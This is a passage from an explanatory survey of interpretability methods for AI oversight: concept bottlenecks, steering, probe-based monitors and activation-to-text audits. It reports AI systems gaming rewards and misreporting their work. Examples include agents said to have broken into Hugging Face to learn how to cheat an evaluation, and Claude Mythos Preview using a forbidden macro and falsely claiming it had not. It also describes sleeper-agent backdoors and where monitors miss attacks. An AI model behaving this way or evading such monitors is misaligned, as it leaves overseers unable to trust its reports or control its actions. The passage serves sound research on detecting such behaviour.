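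Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models that decide through named concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in their developers' own tests. One version makes up the difference by adding a second classifier that works directly from the original activations. Koh and colleagues had already warned about such side channels. If the second classifier also responds to bone spurs, deleting the spur from the concept scores removes only part of the spur's influence on the prediction.

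High accuracy doesn't show that the concept layer represents the concepts it names either. Suppose a network computes a logit of 2φ₁ from two features, φ₁ and φ₂. Someone replaces its last layer with two arbitrary "concepts", φ₁ + φ₂ and φ₁ − φ₂, and a layer that adds them. The sum is 2φ₁, so the answer is unchanged, whatever the concepts are called. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the same thing happens in large networks. If the concept layer is big enough, the next layer can approximate the original answers even when the concept layer's weights are random.

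Their own model limits this by letting only a few concepts count towards each answer. It adds concept layers to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A language model proposes the concepts, and an object detector marks which of them appear in each training picture, so nobody has to label them by hand. The model then compares the concepts it finds in a new picture with those associated with each possible caption or class name. With five concepts per answer, it averaged 71.08% accuracy on four benchmarks, 2.48% better than the best earlier bottleneck model.

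The model's accuracy was on average 3.94% lower than CLIP's when the developers trained the concept layers for the task, and 9.84% lower when they applied the model to new tasks without further training and could not tailor the list of concepts.

In 2025, Sun and colleagues brought concept bottlenecks to large language models with CB-LLM, which also labels concepts automatically. According to Shi and colleagues, a separate language model converts the text and the concept's name into vectors, and their dot product is the label. This takes little effort, but a text can be close in meaning to a concept without exhibiting it. For example, an honest news report about fraud might score high for "deceptive" because of its subject.

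Missing concepts are a bigger problem for a model that writes text than for one that identifies birds, because the next word can depend on almost anything in the conversation. Limiting a text model to a short list of concepts would make it much less capable. Adding a side channel for other information would restore the capability, but then an overseer could no longer assume that everything important passes through the named concepts.

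### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, make the case for alignment explicitly. They study goal misalignment, in which an agent learns a side goal that coincides with the intended one during training but not afterwards. Their agents play Atari video games in three steps:

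1. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed.
3. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about these values, selects the action. The researchers first train a small neural network to play and then convert it into the tree.

In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away. The agent acts by following the tree, so the tree shows exactly how the agent chooses an action from the concepts. On nine games, these agents scored about as well as ordinary deep networks or better, although they needed help from the researchers on some.

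In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent played well, but its tree showed that it positioned its paddle mainly by the vertical distance to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, and that the heights of the two had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

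To test this, they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The concept agent dropped to the level of random play, and so did the ordinary deep agents. Saliency maps for the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible strategy. Hiding the paddle also gives a deep network unfamiliar images, so this failure alone doesn't prove that the network had followed the paddle. The researchers therefore also used a second version, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They argue that the results from both versions cast serious doubt on the maps.

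To correct this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent could play Pong both normally and with an invisible opponent. Its average score in the normal game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before the change.

This is a better result than most in the field because the concepts revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for, a separate test confirmed it, and changing the concepts fixed it. The researchers found the fault because their list of concepts happened to include the opponent's paddle.

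In other games, removing a concept was not enough. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up to her captive child, but agents learned to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earned more points. An extra reward for moving towards the child fixed this. In the skiing game, the researchers first rewarded the agent for being near the flags, but it stopped between them, so they had to add a reward for speed. Readable concepts made these rewards easy to write, though the first version did not always work. Guidance could also hurt performance, as in Boxing, where the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0 when the researchers chose which concepts to keep.

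The method worked because of several features of these games that open-ended systems lack. The agents got the objects' positions from the game's memory, and fixed formulas computed the relations, so there were no learned concept scores through which information could leak. The researchers did add errors to the positions to imitate an imperfect detector, and neural-network versions of the agents played noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. But a detector trained jointly with the player could learn to hide information in its outputs, which random errors don't test for.

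Pong also has only three moving objects, and the ball is clearly the most important one to track. The method could not handle even Ms. Pac-Man, because its list of objects could not describe a maze. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of relevant concepts or a formula that computes whether a text is "deceptive".

The researchers could delete the opponent because the agent can play Pong without seeing it. A language model that deceives its users probably relies on a representation of what they believe, but it needs the same representation to explain something to them honestly.

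## Changing a model's behaviour along a concept direction

In a bottleneck model, a person can correct a concept by changing one number. Researchers can make a similar change in an ordinary network by shifting its activations along a CAV while it runs, which is called steering. Steering tests whether the model responds to the direction more directly than TCAV does, because it makes the shift, usually a much larger one, while TCAV only calculates how a tiny shift would affect an output. Developers also use concept directions to remove shortcuts from image classifiers and to control what a language model learns from further training.

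### Removing a shortcut from an image classifier

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods for making a trained network ignore a known shortcut. Simply deleting the affected pictures and training again would also throw away whatever else the network could learn from them. The simplest version of ClArC leaves the network's weights alone. At one layer, it replaces each activation vector a with

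a′ = a − ((a − z) · v) v

Here v is the shortcut's CAV, scaled to length one, and z is the mean activation vector of pictures without the shortcut. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), z is (1, 2) and a picture with a timestamp has activations (5, 4). The picture lies 4 units further along the CAV than the average clean picture, so ClArC subtracts 4v and leaves (2.6, 0.8). Every picture ends up at the same position along the CAV, so the later layers get no information from that direction about whether there is a timestamp.

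ClArC sets this component to a typical value for clean pictures, so that those pictures change as little as possible, whereas amnesic probing would set it to zero. This works well only if the network represents everything else in directions perpendicular to the CAV, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. It fails for entangled CAVs, such as the original "timestamp" CAV that Erogullari and colleagues removed.

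A second version adds the shortcut instead. If timestamps appear only on melanomas, the developer shifts the activations of some harmless moles along the timestamp's CAV and continues training. The timestamp then no longer predicts the answer, so training favours other features. However, the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* warns that a network can learn to represent the shortcut in a different direction from the original CAV. Freezing the layers that produce the activations keeps the CAV valid.

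The third version, Right Reason ClArC, turns TCAV's measurement into a training target. It adds the square of the conceptual sensitivity to the training loss:

(∇h(f(x)) · v)²

A sensitivity of 0.5 or −0.5 adds 0.25, so training pushes the sensitivity towards zero from either side.

Pahde and colleagues applied this penalty to the skin-lesion classifiers they had trained on pictures with timestamps. They tested each network on clean pictures and on pictures that all had a timestamp. In ResNet18, accuracy on pictures with timestamps rose from 54% to 73% with a pattern CAV, but only to 59% with a CAV from a support vector machine. The pattern CAV also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%. In EfficientNet-B0, the pattern CAV raised accuracy on pictures with timestamps from 55% to 61% and lowered it on clean pictures by only one point. Accuracy was still 25 points lower on pictures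 with timestamps than on clean ones, so the timestamp still had a large effect on the network's predictions.

For VGG16, the researchers also measured the share of a heat map's total relevance that fell on the timestamp. This share dropped from 62% to 26% with the pattern CAV and to 55% with the support vector machine's CAV.

They tried the same correction on sticking plasters beside the lesion, a shortcut that occurs naturally in the collection, and tested it by pasting plasters onto the test pictures. ResNet18's accuracy on these pictures was 79% both before and after correction. The plasters had little effect on this network or on EfficientNet-B0 even without the correction, so there was little to correct.

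Accuracy on altered pictures is a better test of such a correction than the sensitivity that the penalty reduces, because that sensitivity can be zero even when the logit depends on the shortcut. Anders and colleagues had already doubted methods that add a term to the loss, because other researchers had manipulated a model's saliency maps without changing its predictions.

All versions of ClArC require someone to identify the shortcut first. To find candidates, Anders and colleagues compute saliency maps for every picture in a class, group similar maps automatically and look for unusual groups. A person then decides whether a group reflects a shortcut or a legitimate feature.

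### From concept pictures to contrasting prompts

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each one. Every layer updates these vectors. To find a concept direction, researchers use prompts in place of pictures. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) start with 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. For half of them, the prompt first tells the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. They record the activations at a token near the end of each prompt, then use the difference of means, a linear classifier or another method to look for a direction that separates the two halves.

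Only one of these two sets of prompts tells the model to play a character, so the direction may represent playing a character as well as fear of marriage. The researchers could avoid this by using a relative CAV, with the other set telling the model to personify someone eager to marry.

Steering then replaces the activations h at a layer with

h + αv

usually for every token and often at many layers. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. Suppose a model is choosing between two next words, "rain", which fits the conversation and has a logit of 3, and "bridge", which has a logit of 0. The probability of "bridge" is about 5%. If each unit of α raises its logit by 1, the probability is 50% at α = 3 and 95% at α = 6. By then, the model writes "bridge" almost regardless of the question.

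Real models behave much like this. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods in their benchmark, *AxBench*, and found that a larger α always made answers follow the user's instruction less well, whichever method had produced the vector. When they steered at a later layer, the concept became steadily more prominent as α grew. At an earlier layer, it first became more prominent, then less, presumably because the text was becoming incoherent. The useful range of α differs between concepts, so researchers have to search for it for each one.

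### Representation engineering and Recursive Feature Machines

Zou and colleagues popularised this approach in 2023 under the name representation engineering. They used directions to detect and steer concepts that matter for alignment, including honesty, morality and power-seeking. Their method, linear artificial tomography, finds a direction from the differences between pairs of activation vectors. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, the analyst pairs the vectors at random, scales every difference to length one and finds the line along which the differences vary most. This line should correspond to the concept if that is the main way the examples differ, but it may correspond to topic if they vary more in topic.

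Anthropic later made a Claude model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers by steering it with a sparse autoencoder feature for the bridge. Researchers had to search a large dictionary of features for one that matched the concept. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) start from the concept instead and need as few as 64 labelled prompts for each concept.

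Their tool is the Recursive Feature Machine. It learns a function g that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present. Like the classifiers behind concept activation regions, g judges a new vector by its closeness to labelled examples, so its boundary can be curved. The machine then computes the gradient of g at each of the n examples and averages the products

M = (1/n) Σ ∇g(aᵢ) ∇g(aᵢ)ᵀ

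The matrix M shows the directions in which the prediction changes most. In the next round, the machine fits g again, using M to measure closeness so that differences in those directions count for more. After several rounds, the concept direction is the top eigenvector of M, the direction in which predictions change most overall.

An ordinary average of the gradients could miss such a direction. Suppose g has gradient (3, 0) at half the examples and (−3, 0) at the other half. The average gradient is (0, 0), but the products don't cancel, so M has a 9 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its top eigenvector, (1, 0), is the right direction for detecting the concept, but it isn't much use for steering, because adding it moves half the inputs towards the concept and the other half away.

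The curved boundary seems to matter little for detection. Beaglehole and colleagues combined readings from all layers of Llama-3.1-8B to detect whether a text contains or invites false claims. Across four tests, the accuracy of Recursive Feature Machines ranged from 0.3 percentage points below to 2.3 points above that of linear regression used in the same way.

The larger study appeared in the journal *Science* in February 2026. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers looked for 512 concepts in five classes:

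- fears, such as of marriage or buttons
- moods, such as boastful
- fondness for a place, such as Boston
- types of expert, such as a medievalist
- personas, such as Ada Lovelace

The "conspiracy theorist" direction came from 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 others. Strengthening it in a model that handles both pictures and text made the model answer like a conspiracy theorist when asked about the "Blue Marble" photograph of the Earth.

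Directions learned from English prompts also worked in other languages, which suggests they capture more than particular words. The researchers could also add several directions together, and in the 2025 paper they did this to produce dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. Reversing the sign of α should push a model away from dishonest answers, but the same method can also weaken a model's safeguards.

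The researchers tested open models, including three from the Llama family, and reported that newer and larger models were easier to steer. According to UC San Diego, they could not test closed commercial models such as Claude because steering requires access to a model's activations.

### How much depends on the choice of token

When a concept seemed impossible to steer, the method was often the reason. Davarmanesh and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the *Science* study, repeated its test on Llama-3.1-8B. The last few tokens of every prompt are formatting markers that show where the model's answer begins. Using the activations at one of these markers, as the *Science* study had, they could steer 49.3% of the 512 concepts.

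Using a marker two tokens earlier raised the success rate for fears from about 10% to about 75%, but lowered it for moods from 99% to about 73%. The concepts, prompts and learning method were the same each time.

To choose a token automatically, Davarmanesh and colleagues used the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. At every layer, they took the marker that draws most on the instruction about the concept. This raised the success rate to 78.2%. They then replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention, since an instruction may affect some prompts more than others, and steered only at layers where attention to the instruction was significantly high. Together, the three changes raised the success rate to about 95%.

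If an auditor fails to steer a model towards a concept, she can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it, because another token might have worked. Successful steering also calls for some caution, because an analyst who tries enough combinations of token, layer and α may find one that produces the desired text for reasons unrelated to the concept. Testing the chosen settings on new prompts helps catch those that worked on the original prompts only by chance.

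### AxBench and the strength of plain prompting

A developer who wants a boastful answer can also ask the model for one, and AxBench compares steering with this kind of prompting. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 training passages that showed it, and another 72 without it came from the Gemma models' ordinary answers. The detection test also included harder passages that used a related word in a different sense.

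The steering test used ten ordinary instructions per concept and 14 steering strengths. The best strength was chosen on half the instructions and scored on the rest. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it showed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent its English was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, and if any score is 0, the final score is 0. An answer that talks only about bridges and ignores the instruction therefore scores 0.

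| Method | Detection (area under the curve) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best way to change the answers, and its advantage was greater on the larger model. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came closest to prompting among the methods that shift activations along a learned direction. It trains a vector both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to produce the passages that show it.

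The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but was much worse at steering. This fits what Pahde and colleagues found for filter and pattern CAVs.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Most of the generated passages must therefore have contained telltale words. Detecting deception in a real conversation would be harder, since deceptive statements don't have to share any words.

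Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels explained at least part of the sparse autoencoders' weak results. Many of the automatic labels described single words and missed broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and label the features, which then steered nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. This largely rebuts the claim that the features themselves are bad for steering, but the method loses part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, because someone must again name a concept and supply examples. LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

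A smaller test had a similar result. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared prompting with a commercial feature-steering tool on ten goals in two Llama models. Plain instructions did best overall. Steering alone made the answers less coherent and produced less of the desired behaviour than prompting did. Combining steering with a prompt worked better than steering alone.

Steering can also have unintended effects on other behaviour. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering methods on bias, harmful output and false claims, then checked for changes in other behaviour, such as flattery and moral judgement. Strong results depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, so a developer can't assume that a vector that works safely in one model will do so in another.

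These results seem to conflict with the claim of Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, an author of the *Science* study, that steering can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot". But the benchmarks mostly test things that a model will readily do when told to, such as mentioning a topic, and there is little reason to use steering for these. A prompt works only if the model follows it, so an overseer who wants to know how a model would behave without some tendency, such as noticing that it is being tested, may not get a reliable answer by telling it to act without that tendency. Steering is more promising for this purpose, which AxBench did not test.

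### Using directions during training

Fine-tuning a language model on new examples can change its character in ways the developer did not intend. Partly to deal with this, Anthropic researchers proposed persona vectors in 2025, which are directions for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure finds each vector, starting from a plain description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for responses with the trait and for responses without it, at the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

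After fine-tuning, a developer can subtract the vector whenever the model runs, but this is ordinary steering and may make the answers worse in other respects. Alternatively, she can add the vector during fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards, to keep the model from learning the trait. Suppose that the new examples contain a lot of flattery, and that the model would have to move 3 units along the flattery direction to imitate them. Without intervention, training adjusts the weights until they produce this shift. If the developer adds 3v during training, the model already fits the flattering parts of the examples, so training doesn't adjust the weights to produce the shift, and the flattery disappears when she removes the vector.

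In this simple picture, the size of the added shift matters. If fitting the examples required a shift of 5 units, the weights would learn the 2 that the added 3 don't cover. If it required only 1, the weights would learn −2 to compensate, and the finished model might be colder than before. And if the flattery vector also represents warmth, the model may fail to pick up a friendlier tone that the developer wanted.

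Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes unwanted concept directions during fine-tuning instead of adding them. At each training step, it subtracts the component of a layer's activations along each direction, much as ClArC does, so the model can't use that concept at that layer to fit the examples. The developer stops removing the directions after training.

Removing a concept direction during training makes most sense when a model could fit the same examples in two different ways. If every nurse in the training data is a woman, a model trained to identify nurses could learn to detect either the profession or the sex. Removing the direction for sex makes the profession the easier of the two to learn. But if the model can fit the examples only by learning the unwanted concept, training will keep pushing it to do so, and it may find another direction that serves the same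 purpose. Adding a persona vector during training relieves this pressure, whereas removing a direction only stops the model from using that direction. Unlike training against a monitor, neither method penalises the model for a high reading on the direction.

As with TCAV, a developer has to know what to look for, in this case which trait might change.

### What successful steering proves

If adding a direction reliably produces a behaviour, and adding random directions of the same length does not, the later layers must respond to that direction. This is better evidence than a TCAV score for the fourth claim in the argument for alignment, but it does not show that the model uses the direction when nobody is steering it.

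Steering along a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't use that direction on ordinary requests. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two activations exceeds 1, but on ordinary requests only the first ever changes and the second stays at 0. Adding 2 to the second activation produces a refusal every time, even though that activation has never caused one in normal use and monitoring it would detect no refusals. Removing a direction is the better test of whether the model ordinarily uses it. Here, holding the first activation at 0 would stop the refusals, while holding the second at 0 would change nothing.

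Steering often shifts activations so far that they no longer resemble any the model produces by itself. A behaviour that appears only at ten times the natural difference between examples with and without the concept is less informative than one that appears at a shift no larger than that difference.

The resulting text also does not establish what the direction represents. A judge can confirm that an answer is boastful, but the vector might equally stand for confidence, informality or a character who boasts. Researchers can narrow this down by checking whether the vector changes behaviours it should not affect. For example, the label "fear of marriage" is too narrow if the vector also makes the model nervous about dogs and exams.

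Steering results from methods such as ReFT-r1 need more careful interpretation, because these methods train the vector to produce the behaviour. Given enough freedom, training may find a vector that produces the right words through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Successful steering then shows only that the model can be made to produce the behaviour, which fine-tuning could also have shown. A difference of means is not trained to produce the behaviour, so when it steers a model well, it is stronger evidence of how the model itself represents the concept.

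Producing a behaviour is different from explaining it, especially for deception. Adding a "deceptive" direction may make an honest model lie, but an overseer wants to know whether the model's own lies depend on that direction. To find out, researchers would need cases where the model deceives someone without being steered. They could then remove the direction and check whether the deception stops while the model's other abilities remain intact.

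## Monitoring and auditing language models with concept directions

A developer can also leave a model unchanged, measure how far its activations lie along a concept direction during each conversation, and raise an alarm when the measurement is high. Users constantly produce new kinds of input, so such a monitor depends on the fifth claim in the argument for alignment, that a direction still represents the same concept on untested inputs.

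Probes are attractive as monitors mainly because they are cheap to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that having a second, equally capable language model read every conversation could double the running cost. A linear probe needs only activations that the model has already computed. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

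### From a direction to an alarm

Suppose a company wants to detect users who ask its model for help breaking into computer systems. It first decides what counts as such a request, then collects prompts that qualify and prompts that don't. The most useful harmless prompts closely resemble the harmful ones. If the harmless prompts were all about recipes and holidays, the probe could separate the two sets by detecting computer security as a topic. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind included harmless questions about past security incidents, such as how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach.

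The company then trains a linear classifier on the activations, as for a CAV. A language model has a separate activation vector xⱼ for every token, so the probe gives every token a score, w·xⱼ. The company has to combine these into one score for the whole prompt. The simplest way is to take the mean:

f = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

If a prompt has five tokens with scores of 0, 0, 4, 4 and 0, the mean is 1.6. If the same two suspicious tokens occur in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and all the others score 0, the mean is 0.008, and a monitor that flags prompts with a mean above 1 will miss them.

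One alternative is a moving average. Each value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value, and the prompt's score is the highest value. For the five tokens, the values are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 1.5, so the prompt's score is 3. It is still at least 3 when 995 harmless tokens surround these five.

However, taking the highest value makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. Suppose each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of pushing the score over the threshold. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would then cause a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and one of a million tokens about 63% of the time.

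The last step is to set the threshold. A low one catches more attacks and flags more innocent users.

### False alarms and rare events

A monitor's detection rate is the share of bad sessions it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags. Researchers often summarise its performance across all thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

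Suppose three bad sessions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad session scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs of one bad and one harmless session, so the AUROC is 0.83. With the threshold at 0.5, the detection rate is 2/3 and the false-alarm rate is 1/4.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still flag far more harmless sessions than anyone can review. If 1% of harmless sessions score above every bad one and the other 99% score below every bad one, the AUROC is 0.99. But any threshold low enough to catch a single bad session also flags at least 1% of the harmless ones.

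False alarms matter so much because serious misbehaviour is rare. If one session in 10,000 is bad, a million sessions include 100 bad ones. A monitor that detects 93% of bad sessions and has a false-alarm rate of 5.5% would flag 93 of them, along with about 54,995 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Only 93 of its roughly 55,088 alarms, or about 0.17%, would be real.

A flagged session is still about 17 times as likely to be bad as an average one, but no company could suspend users or shut down an agent on that basis. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be real. A monitor like this can therefore only be a first filter that selects sessions for a slower, more careful check.

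Suppose a language model then reviews every flagged session, confirms 90% of the bad ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 84 real cases and 550 false ones remain, so 13% of the confirmed alarms are real, and a team of people could check all 634. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the probe's. In practice, both may well misjudge the same harmless sessions.

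OpenAI monitors its agents in stages, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Activation probes screen the traffic first and are set to accept some false alarms so that they miss less. A language model then reviews the flagged activity for signs such as deception or unauthorised actions, and an investigating agent examines whatever still looks suspicious. The most advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the language model. NDTV Profit attributes this exception to the sensitivity of the probes.

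OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for review. In the example above, the monitor misses 7 bad sessions in a million. A 5% sample would include at least one of them only about a third of the time, and would require reviewing another 47,000 sessions. This sampling is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss over a long period than for catching a particular case.

### Probes for Gemini

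Kramár and colleagues tested whether probes on Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Computer security experts labelled short attack prompts and similar harmless ones. The researchers trained almost all the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then also tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens with a harmful request among harmless code.

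To set each threshold, they weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. The table compares some of the results with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when instructed to classify the prompts. The last column covers attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
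|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The mean missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. The moving average caught these attacks but raised many false alarms, and it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

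An attention probe learns a second vector that gives each token a weight, so that relevant tokens count for more. This works in short prompts, but in long ones the harmless tokens can outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have 148 times the weight of a harmless one. They make up 60% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.15% in a prompt of a million. The version with a sliding window computes the weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest, so distant text can't dilute the result. The researchers chose this version for their later experiments.

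Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The probe's design affected the error much more than its random starting point did. With typical starting points, the weighted error was 0.064 for the linear probe that used a mean and 0.025 for the best design. Picking the best of 100 starting points lowered the error by only 0.008 on average.

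The sliding-window probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one short prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about 1.3% of the probe's alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined probes with a language model. The probe classifies prompts with very high or very low scores and passes the rest to the language model. When Flash received about 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Even a combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash.

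This research informed the probes that Google now runs on versions of Gemini open to the public. Their deployment is among the best evidence that linear readings of activations are useful outside the laboratory. But the probes detect signs of an attack in users' prompts, which an expert can check by reading the text. Deception by the model itself is harder to label. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected also missed 42% of the disguised attacks, and they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

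### Probes for deception and cheating

Researchers can build a probe for deception from only two examples. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a test on a model trained to write insecure code in response to certain prompts and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous and recorded the activations in a middle layer twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no". The difference between the two vectors was the probe's direction. Although neither example contained code, the direction was good at distinguishing prompts that would make the model write insecure code from prompts that would not.

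Anthropic's explanation is that a prominent direction in the model's activations encodes whether a prompt will trigger the bad behaviour, so almost any reasonable probe finds it. Anthropic considers it an open question whether the same would hold for a model that became deceptive without being trained to.

That caution is justified because training taught this model one sharp distinction, between prompts with and without the trigger, and a network is likely to represent such a distinction clearly. A probe that responded only to the trigger would score as well as one that responded to an intention to do harm, since the two always occur together in these models. A model that misled people only when it had something to gain might have no single trigger and no single direction for a probe to detect.

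Reward hacking is easier to study. It means getting a high score in training or testing in a way the developers did not intend, such as reading the answer key. It has become a practical problem for software agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Goodfire's researchers report that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and they built probes that detect this signal fast enough to use while a model runs.

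The word "know" in Goodfire's title is stronger than such a probe can justify. A signal that accompanies cheating could represent the model's recognition that it is breaking a rule, but it could also represent the discovery of an answer file or a jump in confidence. A monitor for cheating may work equally well in all three cases, but anyone who wants to conclude that the model meant to deceive needs to know which one the signal represents.

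### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only the behaviour its developers had in mind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that auditors can use to look for other behaviours. The method turns one activation vector into a few paragraphs of English.

It uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a text z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and produces a vector, AR(z). Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

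‖h − AR(z)‖².

The idea is that if the second model can rebuild the activations from the text, the text must contain most of the information in them. A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle, but it encodes the activations as a list of numbered features instead of sentences.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, because the verbaliser had never received an activation vector as input. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. They then improved the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser wrote several texts for the same vector, and training made the ones that gave a better reconstruction more likely.

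The quality of the reconstruction is measured by comparing its average squared error with the error from always guessing the mean activation. If the first is 0.3 and the second is 1, the text accounts for 70% of the variance. The finished autoencoders reached 60% to 80%, compared with 30% to 40% after training on the summaries alone. The text therefore leaves out 20% to 40% of the variance, which could include a rare but dangerous property.

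The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even to make sense. The two models could have developed a private code in which, for example, the position of a comma stood for something unrelated to the words around it. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

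### Audits of Claude before release

Anthropic used these texts when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. Its system cards, which report on a model's abilities and risks, are the public record of such audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation the model switched to Russian, and the texts generated from its activations mentioned Russian long before the switch, even before the user had mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the switch. The researchers counted references to languages in five such conversations, each with a different language. In each one, references to the language the model would switch to appeared before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers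 suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

In a second case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy there and had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method that traces how sparse autoencoder features affect an output confirmed that the precomputed answer had more influence than the tool's.

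An auditor who only searched the texts for the word "deception" would have raised a false alarm here. The conclusion depended on both the position of the word and the second method.

The most worrying case occurred during the training of Mythos Preview, when the model was told not to use macros (small stored programs) in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. Its written output gave no reason for this, but the texts described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. The false statement was visible in the script, so the behaviour was concerning even without the texts, which added a possible motive.

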